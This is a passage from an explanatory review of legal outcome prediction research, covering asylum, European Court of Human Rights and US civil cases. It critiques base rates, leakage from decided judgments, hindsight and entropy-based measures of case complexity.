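| Chen and Eagel: no forward-looking features | Year by year, averaged | 79% | about 75% | about 17% |

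The early model looks at least twice as good as the later one on this measure, probably mostly because of how the researchers built and tested the models, since extra information should not make a forecast that much worse. Dunn and colleagues split their records at random, while Chen and Eagel tested their model on each year without training it on any data from that year.

The base rates are also uncertain. Judges granted 35% of cases in one study and 25% in the other, though both cover the same court system over overlapping periods. Different definitions of a denial could explain such a gap. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Asylum Rates* reports that in fiscal year 2013 judges granted asylum in 9,818 cases and denied it in 8,736, while another 17,712 cases closed with neither result. The grant rate is 53% if those closures are left out and 27% if they count as failures. Such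 closures are still common. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Immigration Court Data* reports that grants made up 12% of asylum outcomes, denials 31% and "other" more than half. When a case opens, nobody knows whether it will reach a decision, and a model that predicts only "grant" or "deny" ignores the possibility that it won't.

A single base rate for three decades is misleading because the denial rate changed so much. Judges denied 76% of claims in the early 1990s and 44.5% in fiscal year 2012, according to TRAC's *FY 2012 A Record Year for Asylum Cases*. TRAC's *Rise Seen in Asylum Denial Rates* (2014) gives 47.2% for 2013. If Chen and Eagel's cases for 2013 had the same mix, always guessing "grant" would have been right 52.8% of the time, and their 82% accuracy would be a gain of 62%, compared with only 29% against the base rate for the whole period.

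A fair test would train an early and a late model on the same cases with the same chronological split, and the late model's only additional inputs would be information that arrived after opening. The closest available comparison is Dunn and colleagues' table with Chen's later labels, which rises from 78% at opening to 82% at completion. Some of that improvement may still come from inputs that were available on the first day, such as the applicant's language and the judge's biography.

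### Does early predictability mean that judges prejudge cases?

Dunn and colleagues argue that if a model could perfectly predict a judge's decisions before the judge had looked into the cases, the judge must be ignoring every difference between applicants that the data do not record. Real predictions are far from perfect, but some judges are much more predictable than others, and the researchers suggest that these judges may be making snap or predetermined judgments. As evidence, they report that highly predictable judges hold fewer hearings per case on average.

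Predictability alone is weak evidence of haste. In a hypothetical court, three judges read every page of every file, and the strength of the claims before each judge is spread evenly from 0 to 100. One judge grants every claim above 5, another every claim above 50, and the third only those above 95. A model given only the judge's name would be right 95% of the time for the lenient and harsh judges and 50% of the time for the middle one, although all three took equal care. Dunn and colleagues accept that this effect accounts for part of the pattern, but they add that accuracy also varies among judges with similar grant rates for each nationality, which this example does not explain.

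The evidence on hearings is more direct, but Chen's 2018 article complicates it. Judges with middling grant rates hold more hearings than those who rarely grant asylum, as the theory predicts. But the number of hearings keeps rising with the grant rate, so judges who grant most claims don't hold fewer hearings, even though they are also predictable. Chen suggests that they may be collecting information to justify their decisions. The number of hearings may therefore reflect a judge's harshness as much as any tendency to prejudge.

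It may also reflect the court. Random assignment makes judges comparable only within a court, and TRAC warns against comparing judges in different courts. All five El Paso judges in its 2017 report denied more than 94% of claims, while no judge at New York's main court denied more than 59%. Applicants without lawyers also get faster decisions and lose more often. A judge in a court where few applicants have lawyers could therefore have short cases and predictable outcomes without being less careful than judges elsewhere. Comparing judges within the same court, and separately for applicants with and without lawyers, would help rule this out, but Dunn and colleagues do not report doing so.

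Dunn and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the database leaves out facts that matter. If it never records the strength of the testimony, a model will not improve much between the opening of the case and the decision, however closely the judge listened. They reply that this would not undermine their findings about differences between judges, because the link between more hearings and lower predictability suggests that the hearing data contain some information. That is a reasonable defense of the data, but the link is also consistent with missing facts. Judges who hold more hearings may learn more that the database omits, which would make their decisions harder to predict from the first notice.

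The evidence that judges are inconsistent with one another is much stronger than the evidence that they decide hastily. Irrelevant factors also appear to have some influence. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that judges were slightly less likely to grant asylum just after granting it to someone else, and estimated that this changed the outcome of up to 2% of decisions. But neither they nor the researchers in the 2017 studies could tell whether any particular decision was right on its merits, so it is hard to distinguish a judge who ignores the evidence from one who weighs it by an unusually strict or lenient standard.

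### Newer data and a changed court

Later research has not settled how accurate an early forecast can be. Raman and colleagues assembled nearly 6 million proceedings, and judges had granted asylum in only 12.9% of them. Always predicting denial would be right 87.1% of the time on those records, slightly above the highest accuracy they quote from earlier work. Their own model reached 95%, but its main input was a score for how often judges had decided similar cases the other way under a different political climate. Calculating that score requires knowing the decision, so the model was not forecasting it. Since most cases end in denial, a high score usually means a grant. The researchers acknowledge that the score leaks the outcome into the model.

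The 2018 slides extend the approach to appeals. Predictions based on the original judge and the applicant's nationality were 70% accurate, and adding the year raised accuracy to 74%. The slides use Haiti to illustrate the model's limits, because many Haitians lost before 2009 but won after the 2010 earthquake. More recent work has moved to other parts of the immigration system. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) introduces a dataset of 12,375 appeals over employment-based visas and still cites Chen and Eagel for asylum prediction.

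The courts have since changed more than in most of the years Chen and Eagel tested. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that the share of applicants winning asylum fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 5.5% by June 2026, with 94.1% denied. Always predicting denial would now be wrong about 6% of the time, a third as often as a model with 82% accuracy.

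The model might still rank applicants correctly, but its probabilities would be badly wrong. Suppose a model trained when judges granted 35% of claims gives an applicant a 60% chance, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the grant rate falls to 5.5% and every applicant's odds shrink in the same proportion, then:

new odds = 1.5 × (0.055 / 0.945) / (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.16

That is a chance of about 14%. A developer could correct every forecast this way in an afternoon, but only if the model still ranks cases in the right order, and there is good reason to doubt that it does.

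Dunn and colleagues started their forecasts with the judge, but many of the judges are now new. TRAC counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned during fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in 2026, only 43% were serving before President Trump took office in January 2025, and 217 were too new to have decided enough cases for an individual TRAC report. In New York, Schuettler (2025) found in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* that the administration had fired the judges most likely to grant asylum.

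Even for judges who stayed on the bench, a long record of past decisions may be a poor predictor of later ones. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the start, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points.

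## Pending cases, decided cases and the effect of hindsight

To measure how much hindsight helps a model, a researcher needs two descriptions of the same case, one written before the ruling and one after. The European Court of Human Rights publishes both for some of its cases. Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) ran the same three models on each description, so the two sets of results share the same cases, outcomes and base rates, unlike those in the asylum studies. For cases decided from 2016 to 2019, the models' macro F-scores were 0.58 to 0.67 with the earlier description and 0.75 to 0.92 with the later one. The difference disappeared for cases decided in 2020, and the researchers could not explain why.

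### Two accounts of the same complaint

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It rejects most of them without examining their substance, for instance because the applicant missed a deadline. In 2020 it dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible and gave judgment on 1,901.

If an application passes the formal checks, the Court may send it to the government concerned, which it does with about 15–20% of applications. The accompanying document, known as a communicated case, summarises events as the applicant described them and lists questions for the government. In 2014, for example, the Court asked Hungary whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. These documents go online, often years before the final judgment. The government then gives its side, the Court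 investigates, and the judgment contains a new statement of the facts based on both accounts.

Medvedeva and colleagues matched each communicated case to its result by application number. They labelled a case "violation" if the Court found a violation of at least one article of the Convention. The "no violation" group also included complaints that the Court had rejected as too weak to need a full judgment. They left out cases that ended in any other way, so predictions from these models, like those from the asylum models, rest on the assumption that a case will reach a ruling on its merits.

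The models forecast outcomes from the facts and questions in the communicated case. They classified outcomes using only the facts section of the judgment, without the Court's legal reasoning or ruling.

The simplest of the three models, a support vector machine (SVM), gives every word and short phrase a weight for or against a violation and adds up the weights. LEGAL-BERT, a small language model trained on legal texts, could process only the first 512 tokens of each document. H-BERT processed the start of each of the first eight facts separately and then combined them, up to 1,024 tokens in all.

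The researchers used a chronological split. To predict the rulings of 2019, for example, they trained each model on cases decided from 2000 to 2018. They also dropped older violation cases from the training data until the two outcomes were equally common, which left between 640 and 2,264 training cases. Each year's test set had about 450 to 540 cases.

| Year of ruling | SVM, pending | SVM, decided | H-BERT, pending | H-BERT, decided | LEGAL-BERT, pending | LEGAL-BERT, decided |
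|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 2019 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2020 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Up to 2019, every model did better on judgments than on pending cases, by 11 to 30 points. The difference is even larger when measured as a gain over the base rate. The Court found a violation in 58% of the 2019 test cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right 58% of the time. The best forecast was right 67% of the time, which is 22% of the possible improvement over that rate, while the best classification of judgments was right 92% of the time, which is 81% of the possible improvement.

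Testing on judgments can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On the 2019 judgments, H-BERT beat the SVM by 13 points. On the communicated versions of the same cases, H-BERT was one point behind the SVM and LEGAL-BERT was five points behind. A clinic that chose its software based on published scores for decided cases could pay for a more complicated model and get slightly worse forecasts.

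### What went wrong in 2020

The SVM correctly classified 93% of the 2020 judgments without a violation but only 46% of those with one, and the other two models missed even more violations. Yet forecasts for the same cases, with the same outcome labels, were only three or four points worse than the year before. The problem therefore probably lies in the text of the 2020 judgments or in how the researchers' software extracted it, rather than in the cases themselves.

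Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause of the 2020 result, but document length, vocabulary and the mix of states were all in line with earlier years, and the Court had not changed its format or adopted new policies. They treat 2020 as an anomaly. However, a model that scored 0.92 on one year's judgments and 0.56 on the next could also perform poorly in other years.

The forecasts for 2020 were poor as well. The Court found a violation in 67% of that year's test cases, and the three models were right 60% to 65% of the time, so always guessing "violation" would have been more accurate than any of them. The models did poorly partly because they were trained on data in which only half the cases were violations.

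### What the gap contains

Suppose a prisoner complains that his cell was overcrowded, cold and full of insects, and the communicated case repeats all three complaints. The government then produces records showing that the cell was larger than he said. The records add real information about the case, and a model should predict better once it has them. But suppose the judges decide the case on the cold alone. They might describe the heating in detail and leave out the insects, and a model could learn to predict the result from that emphasis, which nobody could have known while the case was pending.

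Both effects would raise the scores on judgments, and the 2021 study does not show how much each contributed. The researchers did rule out a simpler explanation, that the SVM had more text to work with because the facts in judgments were slightly longer, at about 2,000 words on average compared with 1,800. They cut words from the middle of each judgment's facts until they were about as long as the communicated case, and ran the SVM again. Its score rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for 2019 and fell from 0.78 to 0.77 for 2018. The other two models read only a limited amount of text anyway.

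Length therefore does not explain the gap. Medvedeva and colleagues take the result as a sign that the ruling affects how the Court writes the facts, but a shortened judgment still contains both the judges' hindsight and the government's evidence, so the test cannot establish that the ruling has this effect.

The forecasts had higher F-scores for violations than for other cases, which the researchers see as a sign that the models were given only the applicant's version of events and not the government's. That is plausible, but F-scores also tend to be higher for the more common outcome. In the 2019 forecasts, H-BERT correctly identified 67% of the cases without a violation and only 63% of the violations, yet its F-score was higher for violations. The SVM's results fit the researchers' explanation better, since it correctly identified 77% of violations and 53% of the other cases.

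The type of document may also have contributed. Complaints that the Court rejected as too weak end in an admissibility decision instead of a judgment. If the researchers took the facts of those cases from the decisions, a model could have learned to recognise the type of document and so identify some of the "no violation" cases without using the facts. The communicated cases are all the same type of document, so the forecasts would not have had this advantage. The researchers do not report separate scores for the rejected complaints.

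A better experiment would add the government's written reply to the communicated case. The reply comes before the ruling, so any improvement would come from real information, not hindsight. Most of the remaining gap would come from what the Court found in its investigation and how it wrote up the result.

### Removing the clues from decided cases

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* also criticises the 2021 comparison for mixing leakage with missing information. It tries instead to remove the leakage from decided cases. The study used short summaries of the facts to predict whether individual claims in the UK Employment Tribunal would succeed, fail or end some other way. The best model used 5,000 three-word phrases and had a macro F-score of 0.623. A language model then picked out 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to".

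A model trained on those 200 phrases alone scored 0.561, while law PhD students who read the same summaries scored roughly 0.51. But a model trained without the phrases scored 0.616, almost as high as the original model.

Neither figure isolates the effect of hindsight. One of the 200 phrases was "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a common claim over unpaid wages. A worker knows on the first day that this is the claim, so the phrase does not depend on hindsight. The language model's labels matched a law professor's for only 53% of a sample of 30 phrases. Deleting phrases also cannot restore facts that a judge left out. The score of 0.616 may therefore still be higher than a model could achieve using the forms that workers and employers file at the start of a case, which researchers can rarely obtain.

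### How early is a communicated case?

The forecasts in the 2021 study grew out of *JURI SAYS*, a public website for the same court. Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe how the system downloads new documents each month, trains a new SVM on all earlier documents, and predicts the month's rulings from the communicated cases. It also highlights the sentences that most influenced each prediction. They report 75% accuracy, while the 2021 study puts it at around 70%. If 60% of cases end in a violation, those figures mean about 38% and 25% fewer errors than always predicting a violation.

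*JURI SAYS*, a review by the legal technology research project COHUBICOL, found that the site published each prediction only after the Court had ruled, so an applicant could not have used it. The method would, however, work for pending cases. The review also noted that accuracy varied a lot from month to month. The system's creators present it as a demonstration and strongly oppose using it to decide cases.

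The forecasts in the 2021 study look earlier than they are, because the model could learn from rulings issued after the document it was given. A case communicated in 2014 might not be decided until 2019, and the model that predicted the ruling would have learned from every training case up to the end of 2018. A forecast made in 2014 would have been based on fewer and older rulings, so it would probably have been worse.

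By the time the Court communicates a case, it has removed most of the hopeless applications, rewritten the complaint in a standard form and drafted questions to the government that identify the legal issue. A lawyer deciding whether to help someone apply to the Court must do so before any of this has happened. Medvedeva and colleagues expect forecasting from other early documents to be harder.

### Complaints in people's own words

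*Judges Are from Mars, Pro Se Litigants Are from Venus* (Branting, Balhana and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail on the bar-complaint experiment, which used text much closer to what a clinic receives. Members of the public submitted the 5,842 complaints through an online form, and the bar association closed 55.65% of them without an investigation.

The complaint text alone gave a weighted F-score of 0.52, hardly better than the score of about 0.51 expected from guessing "closed" at random 55.65% of the time. The intake staff's allegation codes alone gave 0.70, and adding the text did not improve that score.

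The researchers also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. It was 0.02 for the text, 0.15 for the text plus data such as the lawyer's history, and 0.38 for the codes. They take the last figure to mean that the codes remove more than a third of the uncertainty about a complaint. This is an overstatement, because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, and 0.38 squared is about 14%.

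Staff assigned the codes before anyone decided whether to investigate, and they had read the same complaints that the models were given, so neither hindsight nor new facts can explain the improvement. Each code refers to a rule that the lawyer may have broken, so assigning codes meant translating a rambling story into legal categories. The researchers tried to automate this step too, but of the ten most common codes, they could predict only one with a correlation above 0.15.

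Some of the European Court's gap could have a similar explanation, since a judgment may describe the facts more in line with the legal test than a communicated case does. The weak result from the text may also be out of date, because the models in this study mostly counted words or sorted them into topics, and current language models are much better at reading a disorganised account.

### Newer models, same kind of source

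In 2023 Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. According to Kapoor and colleagues, only 12 of the papers (7%) did so, and the models in those 12 were much less accurate than the others. Kapoor and colleagues say the usual flaw was that the text given to the model included the verdict.

Some studies have used inputs that referred to the outcome. A 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on 584 European Court cases, but its inputs included arguments by the Court that mentioned the outcome. When Medvedeva and colleagues corrected this and extended the work, average accuracy was 75%. Most researchers now remove the verdict, but the remaining text still reflects hindsight, a problem that *The Law and NLP* (2023) also criticises.

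Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much less accurately models predict outcomes without the judge's version of the facts. They collected 657 Chinese civil cases and asked language models whether the court would fully support, partly support or reject each of the plaintiff's claims. Always predicting full support, the most common outcome, would have been right for 39% of claims. GPT-4o was right 50.7% of the time when it read the list of evidence from both sides, and 55.8% when it read the facts as the judge had found them. Across four general-purpose models, average accuracy was 46.7% with the evidence lists and 50.5% with the judge's findings. That difference is less than four percentage points, which the paper describes as a 7.42% drop because it uses a relative figure.

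The researchers recovered 38.5% of that loss by asking the models to predict the judge's findings first and the outcome second. A lawyer could use this method before trial.

The gap is much smaller than the European Court's, perhaps because the models had both parties' evidence in both versions. But Liu and colleagues had to extract their evidence lists from judgments, so a judge had already summarised the evidence with the result in mind. A test with the original documents might show a larger gap.

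The models were also sensitive to the order of the evidence, which matters if a clinic's file mostly contains the client's papers. In cases where both sides had submitted evidence, Claude 3.5 predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff 18% of the time when the defendant's evidence came last, but only 2% of the time when the plaintiff's came last. The true rate was 17%. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer models may be less easily influenced.

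Other recent projects have made less effort to avoid hindsight. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) presents a dataset built from about 16,000 Indian judgments and a language model trained on it. Its stated aim is "more realistic early-phase predictions", similar to a judge's first impression before hearing all the arguments. But the facts come from the published judgments, and law students highlighted the passages that had significantly influenced the outcome. This adds a second layer of hindsight, because the students were selecting from facts the judge had already selected.

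### Language models and the European Court

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent European Court cases about freedom of expression. They gave the model the facts from the judgment, a summary of the relevant national law, and a list, unavailable before the ruling, of the earlier cases that the Court cited in its reasoning.

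Even with the judge's version of the facts, GPT-5.4 was right in only 77% to 82% of 22 cases, depending on its instructions. The Court found a violation in 77% of them, so the best result was one case better than always guessing "violation". With so few cases, the margin of error on the 82% is about 16 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to predict outcomes. It does show that access to those facts does not guarantee a high score.

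The study also suggests that a good explanation is not a reason for a lawyer to trust a forecast. Three senior law students rated how thoroughly the model had worked through each step of the legal test, and their ratings were almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right (a correlation of 0.08).

Even a judgment's facts section can leave out information the court relied on. In a Turkish case about photocopies sent to a prisoner, the model gave one of its weaker answers, which suggested that the authorities had acted unlawfully. The Court accepted that they had a legal basis because neither side disputed it. That information was in the parties' submissions, which the model had not seen.

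Models may also have memorised the cases they are tested on. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised well-known cases, so they used only cases published from April 2025 onwards. However, GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so it could include about half of these cases. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from programming. The original GPT-4 could solve most problems from a programming contest that predated the end of its training data, but not the later ones.

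Telling a model to ignore later events may not keep them out of its forecast. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a test on a US disability benefits case in which the model was supposed to use only information available by 4 June 2018. With a method called "temporal hint", the forecast still relied on a district court ruling from 29 June, an appeal ruling from August and a petition to the Supreme Court from October. All three imply that the claimant had lost, but the test's correct answer was that she won. The model may have invented these events or confused the case with another, so a check for leakage also has to establish whether the events took place.

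Researchers could avoid these problems by recording forecasts for pending cases and waiting for the rulings. The European Court has plenty of suitable cases. It communicated 7,681 applications in 2020 alone.

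## US civil lawsuits forecast at every filing

The studies described so far made one or two forecasts for each case. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting civil litigation outcomes and the evolution of case complexity*, made a new forecast for every document filed in a lawsuit to track how certain the predictions were from the complaint to the last filing before the case ended. (Another version of the study is titled *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*.) Late forecasts were less certain on average than early ones because easy cases end sooner, leaving the hard ones. Individual cases don't, on average, become harder to predict.

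The researchers drew a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 US states. The sample contains 835,190 documents, about eight per case. The cases fall into seven areas of law: torts (mostly injury claims), contracts, employment, intellectual property, business, bankruptcy and property. The hypothetical clinic's evictions would count as property cases, but its benefit appeals fit none of the seven. Plaintiffs won 22% of the cases, lost 44% and settled 34%. Predicting settlement as a third outcome is harder than predicting only wins and losses, but it is closer to what a lawyer needs to know.

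### From a document to a forecast

A language model first reads each document and answers a fixed list of questions, such as who filed it, how much money the plaintiff wants and whether the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. It also writes a summary of up to 500 characters. A second model turns the summary and the full text into embeddings, which are lists of 384 numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The embedding for each document combines it with all earlier documents in the case.

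The software then finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 earlier cases with the most similar records and calculates how often plaintiffs won them. Mackaay and Robillard used the same nearest-neighbour method in 1974, but with a list of case features instead of embeddings. Each document ends up with 98 features. A series of small decision trees, similar to the one in McConnell and colleagues' model, converts them into probabilities for a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement.

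The five most influential features were all plaintiff win rates among similar earlier cases. Information about judges and law firms added little, although judges mattered a great deal in the asylum studies, as did lawyers in the patent study. Lera and colleagues suggest that the pleadings and the results of similar cases may already reflect the influence of judges and lawyers. The asylum models had no description of the applicant's story to compare with earlier ones, which may be why they relied so heavily on the judge.

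The researchers took three steps to prevent leakage. They removed the first document that disposed of each case and everything else filed on or after that date. They compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. They tested the model on the most recent fifth of cases, by start date, and never split one case's documents between the training and test data. The class-action study may not have taken this last precaution with its allegations.

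There are also some smaller problems. Many of the older cases used for training probably ended after the test cases had begun, so the model could learn from outcomes that were not yet known when a test document was filed. The language model also grades how professional and specific each filing is, and those grades could be influenced by case outcomes in its own training data, though few of these lawsuits are likely to be famous. Another feature records whether a settlement is pending, which is fair to use in a forecast made that day but becomes available long after the clinic has made its decision.

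### Right for three documents in five

The model predicted the correct outcome for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome, would have been right for 45%, so the model made 29% fewer errors than that baseline. A simpler model without the text comparisons or the information about judges and law firms was right for 58%, which is 24% fewer errors than the baseline. Basic facts such as the area of law, the types of parties and the rulings so far were therefore enough to achieve most of the full model's improvement.

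| Outcome | AUC, basic features | AUC, all features | F-score, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff loss | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Settlement | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Plaintiff win | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The model predicted settlement too often and plaintiff wins too rarely. It predicted settlement for about two-thirds of all documents. Those predictions included 84% of the documents from settled cases, but only 57% of them were right. Its predictions of plaintiff wins were right 77% of the time but covered only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won.

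When the model gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right for 97% of those documents. When it was equally confident of a plaintiff loss, it was right for 95%. About one in twenty documents in the test, or roughly 7,000, received a forecast this confident. Documents from the same case share an outcome, so these forecasts are not 7,000 separate tests of the model.

Counting documents instead of cases affects the other figures too, because a lawsuit with 50 filings counts 25 times as much as one with two. This may help explain why settlements make up 34% of all cases but 45% of the test documents, although settlement may also have been more common in the later years. The 61% figure combines results for complaints filed on the first day of a lawsuit and motions filed years later, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of early forecasts.

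The model's accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained it on some states and tested it on others. They do not give the base rate for that test, but a clinic in a state without training data should expect less accurate forecasts than the study's main accuracy figure suggests.

Some of the outcomes are also doubtful. Lera and colleagues count a private settlement as a loss if the docket records only a dismissal. They note that their settlement share of 34% is far below the two-thirds that an earlier study estimated for two federal districts. Their share is close to the 30% in Alexander and colleagues' narrower count. A worker whose case is classified as a loss with high confidence may therefore have received a settlement, and incomplete court records may explain some of the model's difficulty in telling losses from settlements.

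### Measuring how uncertain a forecast is

Lera and colleagues measure the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy. To calculate it, one multiplies each outcome's probability by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p log p

For a forecast of 70% loss, 20% settlement and 10% win, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80. A forecast that gives one outcome 100% has an entropy of zero. An even split between two outcomes gives 0.69, and an even split among all three gives the maximum of log 3, about 1.10.

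The researchers call this number the complexity of a case, but it measures only how uncertain the model's prediction is. A dispute over whether a tenant mailed a rent check may be legally simple and still score close to 1.10 if nothing in the court file indicates who is telling the truth.

Tort cases had the lowest entropy, meaning they were the most predictable, and disputes over business, intellectual property and property had the highest. Forecasts were more certain in state courts than in federal courts, and less certain when either side was a company. These characteristics, together with the time elapsed and the results of similar cases, explained 35% of the variation in entropy.

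To find out where the extra text and party information helps, the researchers also sorted the test documents into fifteen groups by entropy, from the most certain forecasts to the least. In the most certain group, the full and basic models disagreed about 3% of documents, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements, against 2% for the basic one. In the least certain group, they disagreed about 45% of documents, and the basic model was right slightly more often. Lera and colleagues conclude that richer information improves forecasts for cases that are already fairly clear but does little for the hardest ones.

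Sorting the documents by the full model's certainty builds in part of that result. Where the full model is most certain, it should be right in most of its disagreements with the basic model. In the least certain group, a forecast might give three outcomes probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31%, so choosing the most likely one is barely better than guessing. Sorting by the basic model's entropy would be a better test, because it would show how much the extra information helps with cases that look hard without it.

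### Why the remaining cases look harder

Average entropy rose modestly, from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to about 0.88 for the latest. If the two less likely outcomes always split the remaining probability two to one, as in the example above, this rise would correspond to the leading outcome's probability falling from about 72% to 64%.

An earlier version of the study interpreted the rise as a sign that "additional filings can sustain or amplify uncertainty rather than resolve it". The current version tests this by comparing cases of the same final length. For example, among lawsuits with 20 documents in total, one can compare the certainty of forecasts at the second and fifteenth documents. With length held fixed, the rise disappeared, and average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout.

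The average entropy of open lawsuits can rise even when no case's entropy has changed. Suppose that 60 of 100 lawsuits are easy, with an entropy of 0.7, and 40 are hard, with an entropy of 0.9. If all the easy ones end within a year, the average among open cases rises from 0.78 to 0.9.

| | Easy cases pending | Hard cases pending | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of filing | 60 | 40 | 0.78 |
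| One year later | 0 | 40 | 0.90 |

After a year of litigation, each forecast for the forty remaining cases is exactly as uncertain as it was on the first day, although looking only at the averages would suggest that the litigation had made the outcomes less clear.

Priest and Klein (1984) described a related effect in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They argued that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, because the two sides tend to settle the clear ones. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain that clear cases tend to settle because the two sides' predictions are closer together. In the model, each side estimates, with some error, how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal standard. If the plaintiff thinks the conduct was exactly at the standard, she puts her chance of winning at 50%, while a defendant whose estimate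 is one standard deviation less favorable to her puts it at 16%. If both estimates are two standard deviations less favorable to her than that, the two sides still disagree as much about the facts, but they put her chance of winning at 2.2% and 0.1%.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than settling. In the close case, the plaintiff expects to win $50,000 at trial, less $10,000 in costs, so she will not accept less than $40,000. The defendant expects to lose $16,000 plus $10,000 in costs, so he will not pay more than $26,000, and they go to trial. In the lopsided case, the plaintiff expects to lose money at trial and the defendant would pay up to about $10,100 to avoid one, so they have room to settle.

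Klerman and Lee find strong evidence that settled and tried cases differ, but not always in the same direction. In one study of medical malpractice, 10% of claims involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, by contrast, juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties had fought out and 37% in cases they had tried to settle. A study of New York City cases found little or no difference in value between tried and settled claims. Priest and Klein's most famous prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of trials under certain conditions, has had only modest support.

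A win rate of 50% would not show that each case was close, because half of the cases could be certain wins and the other half certain losses. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) therefore used forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions to test whether cases were close. Most of the predicted chances of reversal were a little above 50%, and few appeals looked hopeless in advance. However, the justices choose which cases to hear, so this pattern reflects their choices as well as those of the parties.

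Lera and colleagues' results only partly fit the theory that clear cases settle most readily. If it held, the most certain forecasts, those with the lowest entropy, should mostly be for cases that settled, but only about a quarter were. The share that settled rose to more than half at low to intermediate entropy and fell to about a third at the highest. The researchers suggest that many clear cases end in a default or a dismissal because one side never seriously contests them. The pattern is also partly arithmetic, as they acknowledge, because a near-certain forecast is usually of a win or a loss, and a forecast with maximum entropy gives settlement a probability of one third.

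### Does waiting for more filings help?

The flat average suggests that a few more public filings will not generally make this model's forecasts more certain for an open case. It also suggests that an uncertain forecast on the first day is a sign of a long case, which matters to a clinic with few lawyers. A clinic may still benefit from holding back uncertain cases until it has more information.

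The study excludes the documents that resolve the most uncertainty. A dismissal order settles a doubtful outcome at once, but the researchers have to remove it to prevent leakage. The remaining documents are those that did not end the case, so it is less surprising that they leave the outcome about as uncertain as before.

An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual cases. If half of a group of forecasts went from 0.83 to 0.63 and the other half from 0.83 to 1.03, the average would still be 0.83. A lawyer who waited would have learned a good deal about the first half and perhaps found that the second half were riskier than they seemed.

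Entropy also does not measure whether a forecast is right. A model could assign a probability of about 65% to the outcome it rates most likely at every stage, yet be right 60% of the time at the first filing and 75% of the time at the tenth. Its entropy would stay the same while its accuracy improved by 15 percentage points. Lera and colleagues report accuracy for different levels of confidence and compare their two models at different levels of entropy, but neither the main text nor the appendices give accuracy by stage, although they already have the forecasts needed to calculate it. A table of accuracy and base rates at the first, fifth and tenth documents, using the same cases in each row, would show more directly than entropy whether forecasts improve as a case proceeds.

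The model may also be too crude to benefit from a growing record. A forecaster who made full use of every document should usually become more certain about a fixed group of cases as documents accumulate. This model leaves out exhibits, which often contain the evidence, and the language model reads only the beginning and end of very long documents. The software compresses each embedding from 384 numbers to eight before using it as a direct input. Each embedding covers the whole record, so it blends a decisive tenth document with the nine before it.

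Much of what lawyers learn during a case never reaches the court file. For example, a witness may do badly under questioning, or a client may produce a text message that settles the dispute. Lera and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether hard cases are hard because the law is unclear or because the record lacks the decisive information. The difference matters to a clinic because its lawyers could obtain missing information by waiting or investigating, but an unclear law will remain unclear until a judge rules.

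### What briefs and oral argument add

Summary judgment briefs are a good place to test whether later documents improve a forecast, because both sides make their best case in them. *Does Lawyering Matter?* covers only employment cases in which the judge granted or denied a summary judgment motion in full. The employer filed the motion in 98% of these cases, and judges granted 76% of the motions.

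This means that one can predict which briefs will succeed by assuming that the side asking for summary judgment wins. This rule has a Matthews correlation of 0.481, where 0 is chance. The researchers' best model, based on which earlier decisions each brief cited, scored 0.477. Even with two sets of briefs, written after years of litigation, the model did no better than the rule, which uses only who filed the motion.

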